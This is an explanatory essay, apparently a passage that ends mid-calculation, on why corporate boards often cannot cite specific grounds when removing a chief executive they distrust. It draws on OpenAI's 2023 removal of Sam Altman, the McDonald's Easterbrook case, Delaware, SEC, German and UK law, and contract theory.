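# Why a board may be unable to say exactly why it is removing a chief executive it distrusts

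## What does it mean for a board to lose confidence in a chief executive?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In that day's announcement, the directors wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they no longer had confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no example of his lack of candor. Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

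Directors can usually dismiss a chief executive simply because they have stopped trusting that person. Staff, investors and the public then ask for specific grounds, meaning named acts or failures with dates and evidence. In any organisation with a board, the directors may be unable to supply these even when their distrust is sincere and well founded. Much of the reason is that directors see little of the organisation for themselves.

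### What directors do, and where their information comes from

A board of directors is the group with legal authority over an organisation. It approves the largest decisions, advises and oversees the managers, and appoints and removes the chief executive, who runs the organisation from day to day. Saylor Academy's *The Board of Directors* quotes the Business Roundtable, an association of the chief executives of large American companies, which calls choosing and overseeing the chief executive the board's "paramount duty". Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the organisation. In a nonprofit, such as the one that controlled OpenAI in 2023, they owe it to the mission.

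Most directors of large companies come from outside. Spencer Stuart (2025), a firm that recruits executives and directors, found that the average board in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, has 10.7 members. Of these, 9.2 are independent, meaning they are not employees and have no significant financial tie to the company. On 65% of these boards only one member is not independent, usually the chief executive. Independence lets directors judge the chief executive without fearing for their own pay or promotion, but it also means that hardly anyone on the board works at the company apart from the chief executive they supervise.

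Boards also meet infrequently. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in the year that Spencer Stuart studied, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and about a third met five times or fewer. In an earlier survey of US directors (Spencer Stuart, 2024), public company directors spent 242 hours a year on board work, including travel and preparation, and private company directors spent 148. A chief executive who works fifty hours a week for forty-eight weeks works 2,400 hours, about ten times as many as the public company director.

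Several directors in the survey also complained that managers' presentations take up much of each meeting and leave too little time for the executive session, which managers don't attend. They were in the minority, since 74% of respondents thought they had enough time for the topics that mattered and 81% were content with the time for executive sessions. But directors may have enough time to discuss what managers present and still not know what managers have left out. At 39% of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive also chairs the board, and so presides over the meetings at which directors assess the chief executive's work.

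Judges accept that directors depend on a company's officers, meaning its senior managers, for information. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that officers share the directors' duty to watch for trouble. Laster sits on the Court of Chancery in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. He reasoned in part that a board meets perhaps six to ten times a year while officers work continuously, so directors can monitor a company only if officers gather information and pass it up.

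Directors can also learn about the company from auditors, who examine the accounts, and from other executives, who know things that the chief executive may not mention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside to Full Board Independence* criticizes boards with almost no insiders because incomplete information limits how well independent directors can supervise, and senior managers below the chief executive often have insights of their own. Those managers, however, generally report to the chief executive, who can affect their pay and their future. A director who wants to hear from them has to ask, and has to know what to ask about. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified that OpenAI's directors learned of the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

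### Why candour comes before most other qualities

Suppose a chief executive is bad at controlling costs. The overspending appears in the accounts, the directors press for savings or insist on a stronger finance chief, and the next quarter's figures show whether the remedy is working. Directors can handle a weak strategy or a clumsy manner with staff in roughly the same way. In each case they rely on reports they believe, both to find the fault and to check whether it is being fixed.

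A board that doubts the chief executive's word can't use that method. A director who has caught one misleading statement does not know which of the other forty were accurate, and checking them all would be a full-time job. Until they are checked, the director can't rely even on the true ones. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who removed Altman, testified in 2026 that the board had little confidence that the information it received allowed informed decisions, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. That information was the board's main means of overseeing the for-profit business beneath the nonprofit, which was its mandate.

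Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers report, and Laster repeats an older formula under which nobody can blame directors for assuming that employees are honest "absent grounds to suspect deception". Once a director has such grounds, relying on an officer's reports becomes harder to defend, so the director must either start checking them or consider replacing the officer. Laster also observes that directors may discover an officer's failure to report only after the company has suffered serious harm. A board that takes its duty seriously therefore has a reason to act early, when it is likely to have the least proof.

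A board's distrust can be mistaken. A board that meets seven times a year cannot hear about everything that happens in a large company, so every chief executive leaves things out, and a suspicious director can mistake an ordinary omission for concealment. An ambitious colleague may also give the directors a slanted account. Loss of confidence is the board's judgment that it can no longer rely on the chief executive, whether or not any one act would justify dismissal. It often builds up slowly. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that the directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). A board that acts on such a pattern has to persuade people who saw none of it, without the widely seen figures it could point to if it were dismissing someone for poor results.

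### Power, cause, evidence and explanation

Arguments about a dismissal tend to run four things together.

The power to remove is the board's authority to end the chief executive's appointment. It comes from the law and the organisation's rules. Directors normally exercise it by majority vote, and they can generally do so even if no one has done anything wrong.

An executive's employment agreement usually defines "cause" as certain kinds of misconduct, for which the employer can dismiss the executive without paying severance. A termination without cause alleges no such misconduct, and the executive normally receives severance. Outsiders misread "without cause" as "for no reason". In November 2019 the board of McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, without cause, although it had just learned of his inappropriate relationship with an employee. He kept millions of dollars,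 and shareholders sued the directors, arguing that they had grounds to dismiss him for cause. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, threw out the claims against the directors, reasoning that a board may choose a termination without cause even where the facts might support dismissal for cause.

The directors' evidence consists of documents, things they saw and things other people told them. Only some of it is verifiable, meaning that they could prove it to an outsider such as a court. For example, two people may both know what one of them said on the telephone without either being able to prove it.

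The explanation a board gives other people can leave out much of its evidence, so a lack of detail is weak grounds for concluding that the directors knew little.

An invented case shows how a board can lose confidence in a chief executive without proof of dishonesty. A company that makes hospital scanners has seven directors and a chief executive, Brandt. In March, Brandt tells the chair that a large customer has renewed its contract, but in May the finance chief mentions that the talks are still going on. In June, Brandt tells each of two directors that the other supports his new pay plan, when neither does. In September, the head of engineering tells a fourth director that Brandt himself had decided on a delay that he blamed on a supplier. Each incident could have an innocent explanation. After the directors share what they have heard, five of the seven vote to remove him.

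This board has the power to remove Brandt, since its rules require only a majority. It also has evidence from what four directors heard. But it does not have cause under his contract, which lists fraud, criminal conviction and refusal to follow the board's lawful instructions. His lawyer could easily argue that none of these applies, so the company pays him eighteen months' salary. The board also cannot safely explain its decision, because nobody took notes of the calls, Brandt says the directors misheard him, and telling the engineering story would expose the one manager who spoke up. The chair tells the staff that the board has lost confidence in Brandt, but declines to give an example when someone asks for one.

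When a board removes a chief executive because it has lost confidence in them, outsiders are likely to assume that such a drastic act had a drastic cause. At OpenAI, an internal memo that leaked the day after the removal ruled out "malfeasance" and blamed a breakdown in communications. Many observers still assumed that there had to be a bigger reason, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*.

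### Who wants an explanation, and what would satisfy them

The chief executive wants to protect their reputation and severance payment, and often wants a chance to answer. A detailed accusation gives the executive something to rebut and possibly grounds to sue. A vague one is safer for both sides up to a point, though the executive may come to prefer a precise accusation to the rumours that spread without one.

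A court reviews a dismissal only if somebody sues, and what must be proved depends on the suit. If the executive claims unpaid severance, the employer must prove misconduct of a kind listed in the contract. If shareholders sue the directors, as they did at McDonald's, American judges apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors decided properly if they acted in good faith, were informed and had no conflicts of interest. Laster wrote that the rule would protect the McDonald's directors even if their decision had been objectively wrong. A judge may therefore accept a dismissal that the company's own employees don't understand.

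Those employees want to know whether the person they worked for did something wrong, and whether their work and jobs will continue. They are hard to persuade with a general statement because they have dealt with the chief executive for years, perhaps happily, and many have never met a director. OpenAI's board expected outsiders to campaign against its decision. It did not foresee that the staff would object almost unanimously, according to the person familiar with its thinking who spoke to Axios.

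Investors first want to know whether the dismissal points to a hidden problem in the accounts, and who is now in charge. A board can calm them by ruling out fraud, as OpenAI in effect did in its memo, but this also rules out the reason most people would have accepted without further questions.

The public also has a claim to an explanation when an organisation spends public money or its work could endanger people. After the board of Ireland's health service dismissed its chief executive, Anne O'Connor, in November 2026, the government insisted that only the board could say why (*Why was Anne O'Connor sacked, and why now?*, The Irish Times, 2026).

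Directors cannot easily give each of these audiences its own explanation, as the leak of OpenAI's memo showed, so they need one that works for everyone. A specific incident might persuade the staff, but it is also what the departing executive is most likely to contest. Companies usually respond by saying almost nothing. Departing executives normally get faint praise, silence or a line about spending time with their families, according to Axios. OpenAI's directors were unusually frank by that standard because they publicly questioned Altman's honesty, but they gave too little detail for anyone else to judge whether they were right.

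Legal caution or missing documentation can prevent a board from saying exactly why it distrusts its chief executive. Directors may have good examples but withhold them because their lawyers warn that publishing them could bring a lawsuit or weaken the organisation's position in one. Or they may be willing to speak but have only recollections and second-hand accounts that nobody wrote down or checked at the time. The Irish Times' *Tension in HSE board over lack of paperwork to support firing* (2026), published less than two weeks after O'Connor's dismissal, suggests that missing documentation caused a dispute within the Irish board.

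The obstacles can also compound each other, because a lawyer who sees little documented evidence has more reason to advise silence. People outside the boardroom cannot tell from the board's short statement whether the directors are withholding evidence or never had much.

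## Does the law require a board to give reasons?

American law seldom requires directors to say exactly why they are removing a chief executive. In Delaware a board can do so without giving a reason, and the federal rules for listed companies require an announcement of the departure but no explanation. When an American board does have to name specific acts, it is usually because the executive's contract requires it. German and British law require more, though in both countries a loss of trust can be enough.

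### Removing an officer and removing a director

Section 142 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* leaves the selection and terms of officers to the board or to the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules. An officer serves until a successor takes over or until "earlier resignation or removal". The section lists no permitted grounds for removal and gives the officer no right to a hearing.

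A few directors can be enough to remove a chief executive. Under section 141, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, the minimum for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On the invented scanner company's seven-member board, four directors could meet and three of them could remove Brandt. Bylaws can raise these numbers or lower the quorum to a third of the board, so that three directors could meet and two could remove him. Acting without a meeting requires every director's written consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can force the others to hold one.

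Directors are harder to remove than officers. Under Section 141, shareholders with a majority of the votes can generally remove a director with or without cause. On a staggered board, whose members come up for election in different years, they need cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The statute gives directors no power to remove one another, so a dismissed chief executive who is also a director may stay on the board unless the employment contract requires a resignation. A chief executive who controls most of the votes, as a few do at AI companies, can respond to a dismissal by replacing the directors.

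Delaware nonprofits follow the same default rules but can write different ones into their charters. Depending on the nonprofit, either its members or its existing directors choose new directors. The existing directors chose them at OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023, and they announced Altman's removal from the board together with his removal as chief executive. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors over a dismissal or vote them out, but a state attorney general can investigate directors who neglect the mission. US charities also have to report executives' severance in a public annual tax return, but the return doesn't require them to say why the person left.

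A US employer also may not dismiss someone for reasons such as race, sex or reporting a fraud, and an executive who sues on that basis can force the company to give its actual reason in court. If the board gave no reason at the time, a jury may suspect that the directors thought of one afterwards.

### How the business judgment rule protects distrust

A shareholder who sues over a dismissal must overcome the business judgment rule by showing that the directors were uninformed or acted in bad faith, or that a majority of them had a personal interest in the outcome.

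Suppose a shareholder of the scanner company claims that removing Brandt was a disaster. The directors need only have honestly believed the accounts they heard and taken reasonable care before acting on them. The judge does not need to find out whether Brandt really told each of two directors that the other supported his pay plan. The claim would look much stronger if one director had wanted Brandt's job, collected all the stories and persuaded the others to vote without asking any questions.

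Courts sometimes punish a careless process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting at which they saw no documents about its terms. That case concerned a merger, but a board that dismisses its chief executive on hearsay runs a similar risk in principle. It can reduce the risk by hiring someone to check the hearsay. Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, so a law firm's report on Brandt's three conversations would help them even if it contained a mistake. Section 142 requires an officer to keep a record of board meetings, but the record need not include the directors' reasons.

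The rule also covers what a board pays to remove someone. Michael Ovitz left the presidency of Disney in 1996, after about fourteen months, with a package worth roughly $130 million. Michael Eisner, the chief executive, had come to distrust him. Shareholders argued that Disney should have dismissed Ovitz for cause and paid him nothing extra. The Delaware courts disagreed. Ovitz had been a poor fit, but he had done nothing that met his contract's definition of cause. The state's Supreme Court ended the case in 2006.

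### Cause, notice and severance

No American statute defines cause, so each executive's contract has its own definition. A typical one covers fraud or theft, conviction for a serious crime, deliberate refusal to do the job, and serious breach of the contract or of company policy. The executive's lawyers usually get the words "willful" and "material" added. A board may distrust a chief executive who gave it a false account of a negotiation, but he or she may have been careless or badly briefed. To establish cause, the company would have to prove that the falsehood was deliberate and that it mattered.

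Most such contracts also require the company to give the executive written notice of the conduct it objects to and a period, often thirty days, to correct anything that can be corrected. Some also require a hearing before the full board, with the executive's lawyer present, and a vote of at least two-thirds of the directors. The notice therefore has to contain specific grounds, but it goes to the executive, not to the staff or the press.

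This procedure suits some failings better than others. An executive who has refused to move to the company's head office can move there within thirty days. But Brandt could probably do nothing in thirty days to cure having misled two directors about each other, and the directors would have little reason to believe what he told them in the meantime.

An executive dismissed without cause normally receives one or two years' salary, often with a bonus, and may keep shares or options that would otherwise lapse. In return, the executive usually signs a release giving up any right to sue. This arrangement gives both sides certainty, so a board may dismiss without cause even when it has a decent case for cause.

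Suppose Brandt's salary is $800,000, so eighteen months' severance comes to $1.2 million. Fighting him over cause would cost $600,000 in legal fees, which American companies usually cannot recover even if they win. Winning would save the company the severance, so fighting makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above one half. With three disputed conversations and no notes, a lawyer might put the chance at one in four. The expected cost of fighting is then $600,000 plus three-quarters of $1.2 million, or $1.5 million, which is $300,000 more than paying him. That figure excludes the directors' time and any bad publicity. The calculation changes when the executive holds a lot of stock, because the amount at stake can then be far larger than any legal bill.

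### What a listed company must announce

A US listed company must report its chief executive's departure on Form 8-K, a public filing for important events. The deadline is normally four business days, according to *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When a chief executive retires, resigns or is dismissed, Item 5.02 of the form, as the SEC adopted it in 2004, requires the company to disclose the departure and its date. For a dismissal, the requirement takes effect when the company tells the executive, even if the employment ends later, according to the staff guidance in PwC's *Section 217 Item 5.02*.

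The SEC originally proposed making companies disclose why an officer left. Some commenters said this would embarrass executives leaving because of illness. Others warned that an executive who disputed the company's account might sue for defamation, or that companies would have to disclose disagreements between two officers over strategy. The SEC agreed that these concerns were valid and dropped the requirement.

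The SEC kept a stricter rule for directors. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, or shareholders remove a director for cause, the company must briefly describe the circumstances. It must also show the director what it has written and file any letter the director sends in reply. In 2007 the SEC found that Hewlett-Packard had broken this rule by reporting a director's resignation without describing the dispute behind it. Since most chief executives are also directors, companies often state in the filing that the chief executive's departure did not result from any disagreement.

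The different treatment is defensible, because a director who resigns over a company's practices may be trying to warn shareholders, and an uncooperative company could otherwise hide the warning. But investors would surely also want to know that a board distrusts its chief executive, and the form doesn't require the company to tell them.

A company is safer saying little about a departure than giving a misleading account of it. In the 2004 release, the SEC reminded companies that a filing must include any material information needed to keep its statements from misleading investors. A company that reports only that its chief executive has left complies with Item 5.02. If it adds that the chief executive retired to spend time on other interests, when in fact the directors forced the departure, it may have misled investors. These rules did not apply to OpenAI in 2023 because its shares were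 not listed.

### McDonald's and the price of "without cause"

The McDonald's case shows how much money can depend on whether a dismissal is for "cause", and how much a board can fail to know even when it gives a specific reason. When the company dismissed Easterbrook without cause, it announced that he had shown poor judgment by having a relationship with an employee against company policy. The separation agreement was worth more than $40 million, according to the SEC (2023), and Bloomberg Law put the stock-based part at about $44 million. If the board had dismissed him for cause, he would have lost some stock options and share awards. Instead, they continued to vest, meaning that he would still come to own them.

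In July 2020 an internal investigation found that Easterbrook had not disclosed improper relationships with other employees before he left. McDonald's sued him the following month, arguing in part that he had obtained the agreement by deceit. He settled in December 2021 and gave back cash and stock worth $105 million, a figure reported in Compliance Chief 360's *McDonald’s Avoids SEC Penalty with Compensation Clawback Deal*. That was more than twice the original estimate, probably in large part because the share price had since risen, making his options more valuable.

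The recovery was unusual because McDonald's found clear evidence that he had concealed misconduct while it was investigating him. A board that pays severance to an executive it merely distrusts, and never finds such evidence, is unlikely to get the money back.

In January 2023 the SEC charged Easterbrook and McDonald's. It found that he had misled investors about the circumstances of his dismissal, fined him $400,000 and barred him for five years from serving as an officer or director of a public company. It also found that McDonald's had broken the rules on disclosing executive pay, because the company had not disclosed in its 2020 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before their annual vote, that it had used its discretion in choosing "without cause". The SEC did not fine the company, citing its cooperation and its recovery of the money. Neither Easterbrook nor McDonald's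 admitted or denied the findings.

In *Statement Regarding In the Matter of Stephen J. Easterbrook and McDonald's Corporation*, two SEC commissioners, Peirce and Uyeda (2023), objected to the charges against McDonald's. They called the company the victim of Easterbrook's deception and said they knew of no earlier case that applied the pay rules this way. They feared that other companies would read the order as requiring them to explain why they chose one kind of termination over the other. The rules call for a "compensation discussion and analysis", and the commissioners thought they did not extend to a "hiring and firing discussion and analysis".

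The SEC's summary supports a narrower reading. Shareholders did not know that the board had a choice, or that the choice was worth more than $40 million to Easterbrook, and a company can disclose both facts without giving its reasons. But the commissioners had a point, since shareholders who learn that the directors had a choice will ask why they chose as they did.

The rule behind this order may soon apply to fewer companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many smaller listed companies from the compensation discussion but still require them to describe termination payments, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. Morrison & Foerster (2026) noted that the existing requirements stay in force until the SEC adopts a final rule, which the firm thought unlikely before late 2026 or 2027. Ho (2026) reported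 in *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures* that a separate draft proposal to cut back pay disclosure reached the White House for review in August.

### Germany's "important reason"

A large German company has two boards. The management board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints its members for terms of up to five years, as Rose & Partner's *Management Board of the AG in Germany* explains. Only the supervisory board can end an appointment early, and under section 84 of the Stock Corporation Act it must have an important reason. The law is meant to keep managers independent during their terms. Buse's *Revocation of an appointment to the management board* notes that they do not have to follow instructions, unlike the managing directors of Germany's smaller private companies.

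Section 84's examples of an important reason include a gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company properly, and a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' general meeting, unless the shareholders acted for plainly arbitrary reasons. The meeting can only withdraw its confidence in a manager and must leave any dismissal to the supervisory board, according to Rose & Partner's *Dismissal, Resignation and Termination of the Board of Management of the AG*.

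German law requires an important reason for removing a manager, but shareholders can supply one by voting that they no longer trust the manager. Buse reports a ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that shareholders do not have to explain why they have withdrawn confidence. Their resolution is valid even if the grounds for it are inaccurate.

The supervisory board's own loss of confidence, by contrast, is not among the statutory examples, and the board generally needs facts that would justify its distrust. Hiding important matters from the supervisory board can be a breach of duty, but the board must be ready to prove the concealment in court. A board whose distrust rests on a pattern of half-remembered conversations could instead ask the shareholders to vote, but a general meeting of a listed company normally needs at least thirty days' notice, and the manager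 would stay in office under public suspicion until then.

Under German law, the revocation of a manager's appointment takes effect at once and stands until a court finally declares it invalid, which protects the company from a long gap in leadership. But the manager's service contract is separate and may entitle the manager to pay for the rest of the term. Many supervisory boards therefore negotiate a departure and pay for it, so a German company that distrusts a manager may end up making much the same bargain as an American one. Germany's corporate governance code recommends that such payments not exceed two years' remuneration.

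### Trust and confidence in British law

In the United Kingdom, shareholders can remove any director by a simple majority vote under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, regardless of the director's contract. They do not have to give reasons. The director has a right to speak at the meeting and to have the company circulate a written reply beforehand, but may not know exactly what to answer. Removal does not cancel any compensation due under the contract.

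A chief executive is normally an employee as well, and employment law is more demanding. After two years' service, an employee can ask for a written statement of the reasons for dismissal and can challenge the dismissal as unfair. The employer must then show a reason that the law accepts, such as misconduct or lack of ability, and the tribunal considers whether the employer acted reasonably. A law passed in 2025 is due to cut this qualifying period to six months in January 2027 and to remove the cap on compensation. The cap has made these claims fairly unimportant to highly paid executives, who could usually get more by claiming under their contracts.

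The accepted reasons include a residual category, "some other substantial reason", which can cover a breakdown of trust. In *Perkin v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2005), the Court of Appeal considered the dismissal of a hospital trust's finance director, whose colleagues had lost confidence in him because of his manner. The dismissal was unfair because the trust had handled the procedure badly. He received no compensation, because a fair procedure would have led to the same result and his own conduct had caused the dismissal.

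In *Leach v Office of Communications* (2012), the same court warned employers against relying too heavily on loss of trust. Lord Justice Mummery wrote that trust and confidence was not a "convenient label" for any situation in which an employer felt let down. The court upheld the dismissal, but only after examining what had caused the employer to lose trust. A British board can therefore dismiss a chief executive for distrust, but if the chief executive brings a claim, it must show what caused the distrust and that the board acted fairly. The board can avoid having to show this by paying what the contract provides in exchange for an agreement not to sue.

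### Should the law require stated grounds?

The case for letting a board remove its chief executive without having to give reasons rests partly on the executive's control of information. If directors had to prove dishonesty before acting, the executives who were best at hiding things would also be the hardest to remove. Removing an honest executive by mistake is also less harmful than keeping a dishonest one, because the honest executive usually leaves with a large payment, while the dishonest one may do the company harm that nobody can compensate for. The argument is stronger where the harm could fall on people outside the company, who have no contract with it and no vote.

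A rule requiring boards to publish their grounds could also produce worse explanations, because directors would have an incentive to announce whatever they could most easily prove. A board that had lost trust in its chief executive over a dozen evasive answers might instead cite an improper expense claim, which would be true but not the reason for the removal.

But directors make mistakes too, and under the present American rules hardly anyone can catch them. Judges defer to the board's decision, investors learn only the date of the removal, and shareholders pay the severance. Severance also does not repair a reputation damaged by rumour. A director who has to write down what happened and show it to the executive may discover that a colleague misheard or had a motive for passing on the story. If Brandt's board had put the June conversations in writing, the two directors would at least have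 had to compare their memories.

Some public bodies must give reasons for removing a chief executive. The law governing Ireland's health service, for example, requires its board to do so.

Much of this disagreement goes away if a duty to tell the executive is separated from a duty to tell the public. Giving the executive a short written statement and a chance to reply before the vote would meet most of the complaint about fairness and catch some errors. It need not delay an urgent removal by more than a day or two, and the board could suspend the executive in the meantime. Requiring proof to a court's standard is much harder to justify, because the board would then be unable to remove an executive who had kept the evidence from it. Even German law, which starts from the opposite principle, lets shareholders lift that requirement with a vote they do not have to explain.

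It is less clear whether the law should require a board to publish its reasons. Shareholders of an ordinary company can replace directors whose silence they dislike, so they have some remedy without such a rule. A nonprofit's employees, and the people its work might endanger, have no such vote, so the case for telling them more is stronger. But it would still be hard to write a rule that made a board publish more than a sentence about lost confidence when its lawyers were worried about a lawsuit.

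## Why is distrust hard to back with specific examples?

Directors who have lost confidence in a chief executive usually remember the incidents that led to it, but these are often unconvincing when retold because each one is small and most happened in conversation. Some boards are mistaken about their chief executive, and they will find convincing examples even harder to produce.

### Many small incidents

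Brandt, the chief executive of the invented scanner company, could explain everything his board held against him. When he told the chair in March that the large customer had renewed, its buyer had said yes on the telephone, but the paperwork then stalled. He mistook two directors' politeness about his pay plan for support. The supplier really was late, although he had also decided on a delay himself. A stranger who heard only one of these explanations would probably accept it. But to accept all three, a director has to believe that Brandt made three innocent mistakes in about six months, each of which happened to suit him.

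Toner described the same difficulty in a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said Altman could offer an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any individual case, but after years of such cases the four directors who removed him could no longer believe what he told them. Altman rejects this, and testified in 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

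People often judge accusations as a criminal court would, one charge at a time. *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) describes a Vermont police officer tried for sexually harassing a colleague. The court did not let four other witnesses testify that he had harassed them too. The jury acquitted him, and the police department immediately reinstated him. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the department was wrong to copy the court. The jury had to decide whether he had committed one particular crime, whereas an employer needs to know how he tends to behave, and the four other accounts are relevant to that.

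A board can be almost sure that its chief executive has misled it and still be unable to say when. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a defendant is 80% likely to have committed each of two unrelated offences. A court that requires 90% certainty will acquit him of both, although there is a 96% chance that he committed at least one.

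### Conduct that leaves no record

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of deception: making a false statement, leaving something out, and "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. Only a false statement gives a board a sentence it can quote and disprove, and only if someone wrote it down. Suppose Brandt had told the chair, truthfully, that the customer had the new contract on its desk and loved the last batch of scanners. The chair would have assumed that the renewal was as good as done, but even a perfect transcript of the call would contain no false statement for the board to quote.

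A board that faults an executive for not telling it something must show that the executive should have done so. Toner, for example, complained that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Altman answered that OpenAI had regarded the launch as a minor research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post, accepts Toner's facts but finds no clear misconduct unless Altman broke an expectation that the board had set, and nobody has published one. Boards rarely write down everything they expect to hear about, so most executives could raise the same objection.

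### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts call a fact "observable" if the parties to a contract know it, and "verifiable" if they could also prove it to a court. The distinction is central to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), uses the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Both companies may know what the coal costs to dig, but if a court could not check the figure, they cannot simply write a contract that bases the price on it. They also cannot foresee every dispute, such as how pure the coal must be in ten years. So it matters a great deal who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which Hart calls the residual control right. If the power plant owns the mine, it can order purer coal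 and replace a manager who refuses to supply it.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), written to explain their prize, makes the general point that when a judge may be unable to verify how well someone has performed, giving the right person the power to decide can replace a contract that rewards good performance.

A chief executive's honesty fits this description well. Brandt's company could have written a contract under which he lost his severance if he misled the board, but it would then have had to prove that he did. Instead it gave the directors the power to remove him without proving anything, and agreed to pay him if they used it. Requiring a board to prove dishonesty before it removes a chief executive would defeat the purpose of this power. The theory doesn't imply that directors will use the power wisely.

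Financial performance is easier to write into a contract than candour, because accountants can measure earnings and nobody has a comparable measure of candour. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital, which found that investors often gain control of a start-up if its earnings or net worth fall below a set level.

An executive's honesty is in one respect harder to judge than the coal in Hart's example, where both companies can see the relevant fact even though they can't prove it. A director who hears a false statement may later learn that it was false, but only the executive knows whether he believed it at the time. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Even a recording of every conversation might not show whether he intended to deceive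 the board.

Hart describes a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole for getting around the problem, in which the mine's manager states her costs and the power plant may challenge her figure. If it does, she pays a fine and must choose whether to sell coal at a price that would lose her money if her figure were true. Agreeing to sell reveals that she lied. Hart knows of no real contract that uses such a scheme. It would be of little help to a board anyway, because no similar offer would make Brandt reveal what he was thinking during a telephone call last June.

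### Witnesses who work for the executive

The managers just below a chief executive are the most likely to see the executive mislead others, and they also have the most to lose by reporting it. Toner said that two OpenAI executives told the directors in October 2023 about experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before, and sent screenshots to support their accounts. According to her, they later played down what they had said. She also said that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time of her interview, did not answer these claims directly but pointed out that over 95% of employees had signed a request for Altman's return, as Transformer reported. The signatures do not show whether employees acted out of loyalty, fear or a wish to save the company.

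A board can promise a witness anonymity, but the details that make a story convincing often identify the person who told it, as they would with the head of engineering. If Brandt's board leaves that story out, it can cite only a delay that Brandt blames on a supplier.

Fear can also make the accounts that reach a board less informative. Pei and Strulovici model an employer who has two opportunities to misbehave, each seen by a different employee. The employees decide at the same time whether to accuse the employer, and the risk of retaliation is greater if the accusation fails. Suppose the punishment is severe, and whoever judges the case considers the accusations together and asks only whether the employer has probably done something wrong. In the model, the employer is then at risk only if both employees speak up, and so misbehaves at most once. An employee who sees an offence can infer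 that the other probably saw nothing, and so expects to be the only accuser. As a result, accusations become weak evidence of what happened, and misconduct becomes common.

This is a serious argument against dismissing people based on a pattern of accusations. In the model, judging each accusation separately solves the problem, but a board that did so with Brandt would probably reject all three and keep him. The model also assumes that everyone calculates several steps ahead, which frightened employees may not do. Pei and Strulovici find that a milder punishment can help where adding up accusations is unavoidable, because a single accusation may then be enough. Dismissal with severance is milder than dismissal for cause, so boards that pay departing executives may get more honest reports from witnesses, though nobody seems to have tested this.

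### One example stands for the whole case

Toner said in her interview that she could not share all of her examples. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* covers only those she did share, and finds most of them unconvincing. It gives little weight to her claim that Altman failed to disclose his ownership of OpenAI's Startup Fund, since OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it. Her claim that he gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes "could be a big deal", but she offered no details or documents.

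Directors may have to choose examples that expose no witness and break no confidence, and these are often the ones that are already public. Readers tend to assume that directors will publish their best example, so if it is weak they expect the others to be weaker, even though the stronger ones may be those the directors can't share. Toner, for example, said she could discuss Altman's reaction to a research paper she had co-written because the press had covered it so widely, though she thought the press had overplayed it.

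An example that turns out to be wrong harms a case more than a weak one does. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a shop employee whose cash drawer is short on five different days, with an even chance each time that the employee stole the money. The owner then watches the employee for a day and sees no theft, but the drawer is short again. This makes theft a less likely explanation for the five earlier shortages too. Toner may have lost credibility with listeners in a similar way. She said that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had fired him. Paul Graham, one of its founders, replied that Y Combinator had only asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Anyone who believed Graham had a reason to discount Toner's other claims, including those about events she had witnessed herself.

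### What ten incidents are worth

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how weak incidents can add up to a strong case, and how easily that case can collapse. A board starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that its chief executive is untrustworthy. It then considers ten occasions on which the executive might have misled someone, and all ten look bad. The probability of each occasion looking bad is 0.6 if the executive is untrustworthy and 0.4 if not, since honest people also forget things and speak loosely.

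Dividing 0.6 by 0.4 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which measures how strongly one incident suggests that the executive is untrustworthy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which one incident raises to 1.5 to 9. The probability is then only about 14%, so an employee who hears a single example is right to be unimpressed.

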